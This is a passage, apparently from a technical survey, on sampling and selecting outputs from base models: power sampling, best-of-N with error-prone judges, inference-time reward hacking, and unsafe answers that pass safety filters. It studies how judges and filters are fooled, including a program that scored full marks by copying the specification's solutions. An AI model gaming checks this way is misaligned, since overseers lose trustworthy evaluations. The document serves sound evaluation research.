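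Raising each answer's probability to the power $\alpha = 4$ makes an answer that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely. Karan and Du (2025) proposed sampling this way in *Reasoning with Sampling* to get the benefits of reinforcement learning from a base model without further training.

Power sampling resembles sampling at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more predictable. Low temperature sharpens the probabilities of each next token separately, regardless of what can follow it, while power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. To adapt an example from Karan and Du, suppose a model starts with "Sorry" 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts with "Sure" and picks equally between two continuations. The most likely complete answer starts with "Sorry", at 40%, against 30% for each of the others.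 With $\alpha = 4$, power sampling raises the chance of "Sorry" to 61%, while the equivalent low temperature cuts it to 16%.

Swapping the two words in this example would make power sampling favour compliance just as strongly, because the method uses only the probabilities of the answers and has no information about which is better.

Nobody can compute the sum in the formula, because it covers every possible answer. Karan and Du's sampler avoids it by comparing two answers at a time, much as QAlign does, but with the model's own probability in place of a reward model's score. It writes a block of 192 tokens, then tries ten times to rewrite the text from a random position onwards. If $y$ is the old text and $y'$ the new one, it keeps the new one with probability

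$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(y')^{\alpha}}{\pi(y)^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ as a revision of $y$. The second fraction corrects for the fact that the model proposes some revisions more readily than others. After the ten attempts, the sampler adds another block.

The table gives the results for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, beside a version that Karan and Du trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems.

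| Test | Standard sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |

Power sampling came close to the trained model on maths and beat it on programming and helpfulness, which the training had not covered. Low temperature alone produced more than half of the gain in maths. AlpacaEval comes closest of these tests to measuring behaviour. It measures how often GPT-4-turbo prefers the model's reply to a reply GPT-4-turbo wrote itself, and power sampling raised that rate by only about 1.5 points.

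The gain in programming may also be smaller than it looks. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on the same problems and got 64.0% with standard sampling and 76.2% with Karan and Du's method. That is an improvement of 12 points, compared with 29 in the original results.

### Making it faster

Karan and Du's sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and it must make its revisions one after another. Azizi and colleagues measured a 28-fold slowdown on MATH500. Their own method writes many candidates in parallel, regularly dropping those that fit the sharpened distribution poorly and copying those that fit it well. It scored 71.5% and took only 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, though running candidates in parallel saves more time than computation.

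Other versions keep the revisions but choose better places for them. A solution's strategy often depends on a few early choices, and a random rewrite usually starts too late to reconsider them. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu restart from points where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. Guo, Guo and colleagues skip blocks in which the model is confident throughout, which made the sampler in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) up to 12.6 times faster. *REWIND* (2026) scored 77.6% on MATH500 by going back to a rise in uncertainty, compared with 75.2% for restarting from a random point nearby and 72.6% for the original random revisions.

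The choice of restart point would matter for refusals too, since a model usually commits to refusing or complying in its first few words. If it does so within the first 10 tokens of a 200-token answer, restarting from a random point has a 5% chance of reopening the decision. The faster samplers, which look for uncertainty, would help if the model was uncertain in those tokens, but they would be unlikely to restart there if it complied with high confidence.

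### Does it hold up on harder problems?

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested Karan and Du's sampler on newer base models and harder problems, using the original settings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Standard sampling | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
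| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 74.60 | 75.98 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 46.80 | 46.15 | 49.65 | 59.27 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

On MATH-500, power sampling improved on standard sampling by 2.35 to 3.50 points, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME it had no consistent advantage over standard sampling or greedy decoding. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues used a stronger baseline, standard sampling at a fairly low temperature of 0.6.

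Power sampling also made long answers worse. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is probably a side effect of the objective, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict, and a sampler that favours probable text will tend to keep it.

Where power sampling did help, it mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. Over eight attempts at each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 at least once with power sampling and 408 with standard sampling. Standard sampling had missed only two of those 400. An operator wants this consistency only on prompts where the model already tends to behave well.

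In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether these samplers produce the sharpened distribution. With the parallel method, the final candidates in one test came from only six different beginnings, and changing $\alpha$ had little effect. They argue that the samplers instead search for high-probability text, which simpler methods can also do. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's base model scored 63.1% at low temperature and 70.6% with the parallel sampler. Drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token scored 67.2%, and keeping the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens scored 70.0%.

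They then fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. Although fine-tuning isn't selection, it shows what a more faithful sampler would produce. Fine-tuning gave the best results of any method on one post-trained model, but the base model ended up giving answers that were much too short.

### When the likely answer is the wrong one

That collapse happens because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A ten-token refusal whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about one in a thousand. For a particular 300-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, it is about two in a hundred trillion. Exact power sampling would overwhelmingly favour the short refusal, even if the model usually answers. On a dangerous request this would look like good behaviour, but the model would probably also refuse harmless ones.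 Karan and Du's tests included no harmful requests, so they don't show how strong this effect is.

Preferring probable answers also penalises good behaviour that can take many forms. Yang and colleagues found this when they combined power sampling with majority voting on reasoning tests. Accuracy fell in seven of nine pairings of model and test, by up to 18.5 points, even though power sampling could make correct answers more common overall.

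Sharpening can favour a wrong answer when the probability of the correct one is split across several lines of reasoning. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, each with a probability of 18%, one leads to a particular wrong answer with a probability of 30%, and many rare answers make up the remaining 16%. The correct answer has 54% of the probability and would win a vote, but after sharpening with $\alpha = 4$, the wrong answer has 72%. In conversation, sharpening could similarly favour a cliché over a thoughtful reply to someone who is grieving, because the thoughtful reply could take hundreds of forms. Yang and colleagues corrected much of this bias by ranking answers within each problem and limiting how much the top ones could be favoured.

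There is some evidence that a base model's more probable answers to reasoning problems are more often correct. There is less reason to expect its more probable replies to be better behaved. Text on the web contains many insults, confident errors and people telling others what they want to hear, and a model can learn that such replies are common without any sign that they are bad. In the earlier comparison of Llama and Qwen models, base models already leaned towards opinions stated in the prompt. If the agreeable answer is the most probable one, power sampling and voting would both make it more frequent. The operator could still reject it through self-evaluation, by asking the model directly whether the answer is true or harmful, but only if the model can tell.

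The prompt also affects which behaviour is common. Pythia 12B rarely refused harmful requests when it had only a bare template, so sharpening would probably have made it refuse even less often. Sharpening could not have raised the refusal rate with the prompt that already made it refuse every request.

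## What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

In the worked example, a perfect judge choosing among four samples removed nearly every bad output. Real judges, including models that evaluate their own answers, accept some bad outputs (false passes) and reject some good ones (false rejections). Drawing more samples usually makes up for false rejections, but it can't correct a false pass.

### How many accepted outputs are bad?

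Suppose that 82% of a model's outputs are good, and that the judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs it accepts 779 good ones and 18 bad ones, so about 2.3% of the accepted outputs are bad. In general, if $p$ is the share of outputs that are good, $\tau$ the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of bad outputs that it accepts, then

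$$\Pr[\text{bad} \mid \text{accepted}] = \frac{f(1-p)}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. An output that the judge accepts on the fiftieth draw is as likely to be bad as one that it accepts on the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the chance of ending up with a good output within $N$ draws:

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

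In the example this is 77.9% with one draw and 97.6% with four, and it never exceeds 97.7%.

The share of accepted outputs that are bad depends heavily on how often the model behaves well on the prompt. The table shows this share for a judge that accepts 95% of good outputs.

| Good outputs on the prompt | Judge accepts 10% of bad outputs | Judge accepts 1% of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
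| 82% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 19.7% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 91% | 51% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a judge that never rejects a good output, and proves that the share of accepted outputs that are bad always rises as the model's success rate falls.

Resampling can therefore raise the average share of accepted outputs that are bad, even though it leaves the share on each prompt unchanged. The earlier model behaves well 95% of the time on four-fifths of prompts and 30% of the time on the rest. If the operator draws one output per prompt, 2.3% of the accepted outputs are bad. If the operator resamples until every prompt has an accepted output, 4.4% are bad, because most of the extra draws go to the hard prompts.

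### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false passes in two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each set's original tests as the judge, then checked the passing programs against much larger sets of hidden tests. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

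The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling would have let those models match its accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues speculated that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code whose errors the tests miss.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation, that weaker models write more wrong programs to begin with. Later results in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* support this, showing that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass. But stronger models write so few wrong programs that a smaller share of their passing programs can still be wrong.

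Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts an operator should allow. They gave one point for a correct program, zero for no program, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they treated computation as free. Easy tasks were solvable in a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a pass was more often false. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

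If a good output earns one point and a bad one loses $c$ points, an output is worth accepting only if its chance of being bad is below $1/(1+c)$. For a penalty of four, that threshold is 20%, just above the 19.7% in the table for prompts where the model behaves well 30% of the time. An operator who considers a harmful answer eight times as bad as a good answer is good should abstain on those prompts, because the threshold is then about 11%.

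These results come from models that are now several generations old, and the best limit on attempts varied between them. For the Code Llama models, false passes increased only slowly with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

### Are newer judges more reliable?

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges used in training on reasoning problems, shows that false positives are still common. On MATH-500, one language-model judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Some judges accept answers with no content. When the answer was a single symbol or a stock opening for a line of reasoning, the average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

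Other judges are too strict. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If these error rates held in the worked example, 0.7% of the outputs the strict judge accepted would be bad, compared with 8.1% for the lenient one on MATH-500. The operator would need 2.0 draws per accepted output instead of 1.3, a small increase for so many fewer bad outputs.

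Drawing more samples can make up for false rejections only if the judge accepts some of the good outputs on every task. Stroebl and colleagues wondered whether a judge might reject every correct answer to a task, but weren't sure that this happened in practice. It does in *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models write programs that check the work of AI agents. Between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from checking programs that rejected everything on their task.

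When people check a judge carefully, they find that it both rejects good outputs and passes bad ones. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own tests, including 24 that caused false rejections and two that caused false passes. One task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow. A 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything, by using the exact solutions printed in the task's specification.

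Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they make the same mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote makes accepted answers worse if it raises the acceptance rate of bad answers by a larger factor than that of good ones. For example, if voting raises acceptance of good answers from 90% to 95% but acceptance of bad ones from 20% to 30%, a larger share of accepted answers will be bad. Voting made accepted answers worse on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

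The same work describes how to choose the number of samples, the number of judges and how strict the judges should be. The operator collects a small set of tasks, typically with 8 to 64 outputs each, and labels which outputs are correct. A program fits the formula to those labels and predicts the best settings for new tasks. Its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible ones. The method requires reliable labels for tasks similar to those the system will face.

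### Why the highest score is often a mistake

A candidate's score combines its true quality with the judge's error, so a candidate can win best-of-N because it is good or because the judge overrates it. With more candidates, the winner tends to be more overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins and pays too much.

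Suppose the judge's score is an output's quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow the same normal distribution. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then scores, on average, about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but only about 1.8 of that is better quality and the rest is error. Selection still helps in this case, but it does harm when the judge gives its highest scores to bad outputs.

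*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives two examples of a reward model misranking answers. On a grade-school maths problem about laundry, one answer states that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, but then takes half of David's 100 pounds instead of half of Sarah's 400. Its steps are neatly laid out, and the reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 answers. On another problem, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

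### What a judge's errors can cost

Huang and colleagues' proofs, mentioned earlier, use two quantities to limit how well selection can work. The first is the judge's mean squared error on the model's ordinary outputs:

$$\varepsilon^2(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $r^*$ is an output's true quality and $\hat r$ is the judge's score. The second, the coverage coefficient, compares the model $\pi$ with a better-behaved model $\pi^*$ that the operator would like to match:

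$$C(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If $\pi^*$ simply leaves out the bad outputs, $C$ is $1/p$, which is 1.2 when 82% of outputs are good and 20 when 5% are. Huang and colleagues proved that for any selection method, and any $C$ of at least 16 that the model allows, there is a case in which the method's average quality falls short of the better model's by at least

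$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In the worst case, with $C = 20$ and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at least 0.11. The loss may be much smaller for a judge with the same average error if its errors are on outputs that would never be selected.

For best-of-N, they proved that the loss is at most a constant times

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon^2)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

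once $N$ is large enough, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good one. The second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the judge badly overrates. The best $N$ balances the two, but even then best-of-N can do worse than the best possible method, unless coverage is good in a stricter sense that applies to every output.

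With a small reward model called OASST, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising.

To prevent the fall, Huang and colleagues replaced best-of-N with a form of rejection sampling that aims at a fixed target:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\}$$

The sampler first uses a batch of scored candidates to estimate $\lambda$, a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. It then goes through candidates one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff. No output can become more than roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as before, however large its score error. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, so its limit loosens as the operator draws more samples, whereas the limit here depends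 only on $\beta$. Extra samples only bring the result closer to the target.

The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, relative to ordinary sampling from the small model Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates per question. The margins of error are about one point.

| Reward model | Size (billions of weights) | Best-of-N | Pessimistic rejection sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 | −5.6% | +0.9% |
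| Gemma-RM | 2 | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Switching to a better reward model made far more difference than switching to a better sampler. In the other tests, on harder maths and on exam questions, most differences between the samplers were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic sampler, because Huang and colleagues reported its results for the best $\beta$. In theory the best value depends on the judge's error and the coverage coefficient, and an operator seldom knows either.

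### Stopping before selection does harm

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the rise and fall in average true quality as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N. Their theorem proves only that this average changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

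For example, suppose a judge ranks outputs perfectly except that its top 5% are worthless. If the quality of the rest runs from 0 to 0.95 in line with their rank, best-of-N gives an average quality of

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,0.95^{\,N+1}$$

This is 0.45 with one sample, 0.62 with four, 0.39 with 16 and 0.04 with 64. The judge assesses 95% of outputs correctly, but an operator who draws 64 candidates nearly always ends up with one of the 5% it misjudges.

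Since there is at most one peak, it is easy to find if the operator can measure true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure takes a set of outputs with both the judge's scores and true scores, and calculates the value of $N$ beyond which more selection stops helping. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate. A third option, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its output distribution is very close to the reward-tilted distribution described earlier, with a KL divergence gap of at most 0.007 in their calculations.

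They tested this with small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, whose scores stood in for true quality. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement between people. Where true quality rose and then fell with more selection, all three tuned methods stopped near the peak. Where higher scores from the small model consistently meant lower true quality, the best setting was no selection. In a separate simulation, they made the scores misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Tuned soft selection then gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N with around 50 or more samples.

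HedgeTune needs true scores before deployment, either from people or from a judge that is more reliable but too slow to run on every query. It also produces one setting for all prompts, although the turning point can differ between prompts. If new prompts are harder than those in the calibration set, the setting may allow too much selection.

Soft selection worked less well in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studied models that control robots. With 75 candidates and several kinds of judge error, no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations. To choose a setting, an operator would have needed to know what kind of mistakes the judge made.

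### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block try to detect when a reward model's score is unreliable. Their method, which they call caution, trains a small network on typical answers from the language model. The network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity as it reads an answer. It predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, so its error indicates how far an answer is from what it has seen. The operator then ranks candidates by

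$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the reward model's internal activity, $P$ is the network's prediction and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers, but nobody has to label which answers are good.

They tested it with Llama 3.2 3B and the OASST reward model, training the network only on GSM8K problems. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

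| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| Varied hard reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K, but on both harder tests, ignoring the reward model entirely gave the best results. Yu and colleagues think the reward model had learned to favour answers that looked good, and that on hard problems this outweighed any ability it had to recognise correct ones.

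Some of the improvement may come from filtering out answers that a grading program couldn't read. The wrong laundry answer, which the penalty moved from 1st to 996th, also failed to give its result in the required form. The MATH-500 scores are also surprisingly low, since a Llama 3.2 3B model solved about 47% of those problems in the power-sampling tests described earlier.

Yu and colleagues expect caution to work for safety as well, but tested it only on reasoning. The penalty favours typical answers, so, like majority voting, it works against refusals when a model usually complies. The operator therefore needs to know that the typical answers are acceptable. The operator must also choose the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, between 0 (the reward model alone) and 1 (the penalty alone). On GSM8K, values of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best.

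### When unsafe answers pass the safety filter

Many systems use two judges: a safety filter that removes dangerous candidates and a reward model that picks the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* how the errors of the two can combine. The filter lets a few unsafe candidates through, and the reward model may then rank one of them highest. They call it safety hacking when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

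The risk depends on which candidates get the highest scores. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe output. The system then returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. Wachi and colleagues proved that, with enough candidates, this can happen however small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are. Measuring each judge's average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the combination is safe.

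In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of outputs were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe outputs as on the safe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When they made the errors equally large for both groups, the share fell to zero by 32 candidates.

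They then had Qwen 2.5 7B, a post-trained model, answer each of 714 harmful requests 256 times. Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma filtered the answers, Beaver or Skywork ranked them, and a separate classifier labelled which were actually unsafe. The table divides the unsafe answers that the system returned into cases where no safe answer had passed the filter and cases where an unsafe answer outscored a safe one. All figures exclude requests for which the filter rejected every answer.

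| Filter and reward model | Candidates | Unsafe answers returned | No safe candidate passed | Unsafe candidate outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, either reward model | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

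With more candidates, there was nearly always a safe one to choose, but Beaver often scored an unsafe one higher. It may have scored detailed answers to dangerous requests as more helpful than refusals, but the experiment didn't test this. With Skywork, the same candidates and filter gave a lower rate of unsafe answers than taking a single sample. GPT-5 mini, which rated answers for both safety and usefulness, also gave Beaver's choices lower ratings as the number of candidates grew. The classifier that labelled answers as safe or unsafe makes mistakes, so the exact percentages are less certain than the contrast between the two reward models.

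A base model would produce more unsafe answers for the filter to catch. On HarmBench, 48% of the answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B were harmful. At that rate, if a filter accepted 10% of harmful answers and 95% of safe ones, about 9% of the accepted answers would be harmful before any ranking.

The simplest way to avoid making this worse is to pick at random among the answers that pass, which keeps the risk at the level the filter leaves but gives up any gain in quality. Wachi and colleagues also adapted Huang and colleagues' sampler to work after a filter. If a share $\kappa$ of accepted outputs is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

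$$\kappa + \sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

for any number of candidates, where $R$ is the range of scores after the operator cuts off extreme values. With the worked example's 2.3% and $\beta$ equal to $R$, the limit is 17%, so it rules out near-certain failure but doesn't guarantee safety. With Skywork this sampler also did worse than plain best-of-N at 256 candidates, returning unsafe answers 8.7% of the time instead of 6.8%. To choose between them, an operator would need to know whether the reward model gives its highest scores to safe or unsafe answers, which requires safety labels that don't come from the filter itself.

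## What if the model rarely or never produces a good answer?

Even a perfect judge has to wait for the model to write something good. If each output is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the first good one comes on draw $k$ is $(1-p)^{k-1}p$. The average number of draws is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,p = \frac{1}{p}$$

Drawing exactly this many samples still yields no good answer more than a third of the time, so the table also shows how many samples give a 95% chance of at least one good answer.

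| Chance that one output is good | Average draws needed | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 |

At 500 tokens per answer, 10,000 draws use five million tokens for a single reply. A few prompts that need this many draws can use up most of a budget. If one prompt in a hundred has a $p$ of 0.01% and the model always succeeds on the first draw for the others, the average is about 101 draws per prompt, and nearly all of the draws go to the hard one.

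The judge also has to be far more accurate when good outputs are this rare. Suppose $p$ is 0.01% and the judge accepts 95% of good outputs. For at least half of the accepted outputs to be good, the judge can accept no more than about one in every 10,500 bad outputs.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

Rare good answers take many samples to find, and some errors are systematic, so nearly all samples share them. Sampling alone can't show that a good answer is impossible. If the probability $p$ of a good output were 3%, a hundred bad outputs in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

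The best-known systematic errors are imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. TruthfulQA is a set of questions chosen because they tend to produce such answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models can replicate factual errors in their training text, and that post-training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An operator who skips post-training doesn't get that reduction.

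Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common repeated errors are. They took questions that a model got wrong under greedy decoding, drew 15 random samples for each, and called the error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama assistants with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

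Checks that rely on disagreement between samples can't catch self-consistent errors, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On science questions, one such check scored 0.88 on Llama 3.1 8B's varying errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.46 on its self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.63 on the self-consistent errors. More sampling may still have produced a correct answer to some of these questions, since an answer with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all 15 about a fifth of the time. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a fairly low temperature, which makes repetition more likely.

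*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests terms that online communities use in their own way. In 93 of the 229 cases where greedy decoding gave a wrong answer, ten random samples all gave the same wrong answer.

Numerical estimates make it possible to measure how much of an error the samples share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured each error in powers of ten and divided it into three parts:

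$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the further error shared by all its answers to question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the variation in answer $k$. For the typical model, $c_j$ made up about 91% of the variance. Averaging thirty answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas answers with no bias on any question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature changed the error of the averages by at most about 1%. Letting copies of a model debate removed 93% of their disagreement but did not change the shared error.

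Unlike averaging, selection with a perfect judge could pick out the closest estimate, but it might take many samples to get one close to the true value. In the same figures, the typical shared error is about 3.1 times the typical variation between samples, so if the variation followed a normal distribution, only about one answer in a thousand would reach the true value. This is a rough guide, because the real errors include more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

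Candidates from a different model may help, though the evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen 2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's error was consistent. That is a strict test, since it excludes cases where Llama made the same mistake only some of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, no mixture of models beat its most accurate member.

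These experiments tested models on facts and estimates, so they are indirect evidence about behaviour. Flattery could follow the same pattern, because the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 already tended to agree with opinions stated in the prompt. On questions where that tendency is strong, most candidates will share it.

### Putting better examples in the prompt

The easiest way to make good outputs more common is to change the prompt. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) shows the base version of Llama 2 7B giving repetitive, meaningless text when it receives a bare question. With chat-format markers around the same question, it gives a sensible answer but doesn't stop when the answer ends. A prompt can easily raise $p$ from 1% to 10%, which cuts the expected number of draws from 100 to 10.

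URIAL used the same few examples for every request. Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, choose examples to suit each request:

1. The method searches a collection of examples for ones that resemble the request and have high reward scores.
2. The language model rewrites them in the format and style of the task.
3. The rewritten examples go into the prompt, and the model generates N candidates.
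4. A reward model picks the best candidate, as in ordinary best-of-N.

In Lei and colleagues' tests on safety and maths, the method gave better results from the same number of candidates. But it needs a collection of good examples, and if the reward model overrates some of them, the prompt will steer the candidates towards their faults.

A prompt can also supply facts the model lacks, with limited success. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, adding the definition of a Reddit term fixed fewer than a third of the errors on average.

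### Selecting an answer piece by piece

Rare good answers are much easier to find if a judge can score unfinished answers. Suppose a good answer needs four good passages in a row, and each passage has a 10% chance of being good. On average, only one complete answer in 10,000 is good, so the model has to write about 40,000 passages to produce one. If the operator instead selects a good passage at each step before generating the next, each step takes 10 tries on average, or 40 passages in total.

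Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, draw more candidates for the opening of an answer than for later parts. For example, they might draw six candidates for the first of four blocks, then three, two and one, instead of three for each. They compared this with best-of-30, using the same amount of computation, on eight models and four sets of prompts. GPT-4.1 judged whether each method's answer beat an ordinary answer from the same model, and the block method won more often in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and prompt set. On harmful questions, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate was 89% with the block method and 75% with best-of-30.

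An answer can beat a dangerous one and still be dangerous, so these win rates don't show what share of answers are safe. The method also can't return to an earlier block, which is a problem when a good opening leads to a bad ending.

### Adding a reward to each token

Token-level guidance changes the probabilities themselves. If $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $y_t$ is a possible next token, the guided probability is

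$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,e^{\,w V(x,\,y_{\le t})}$$

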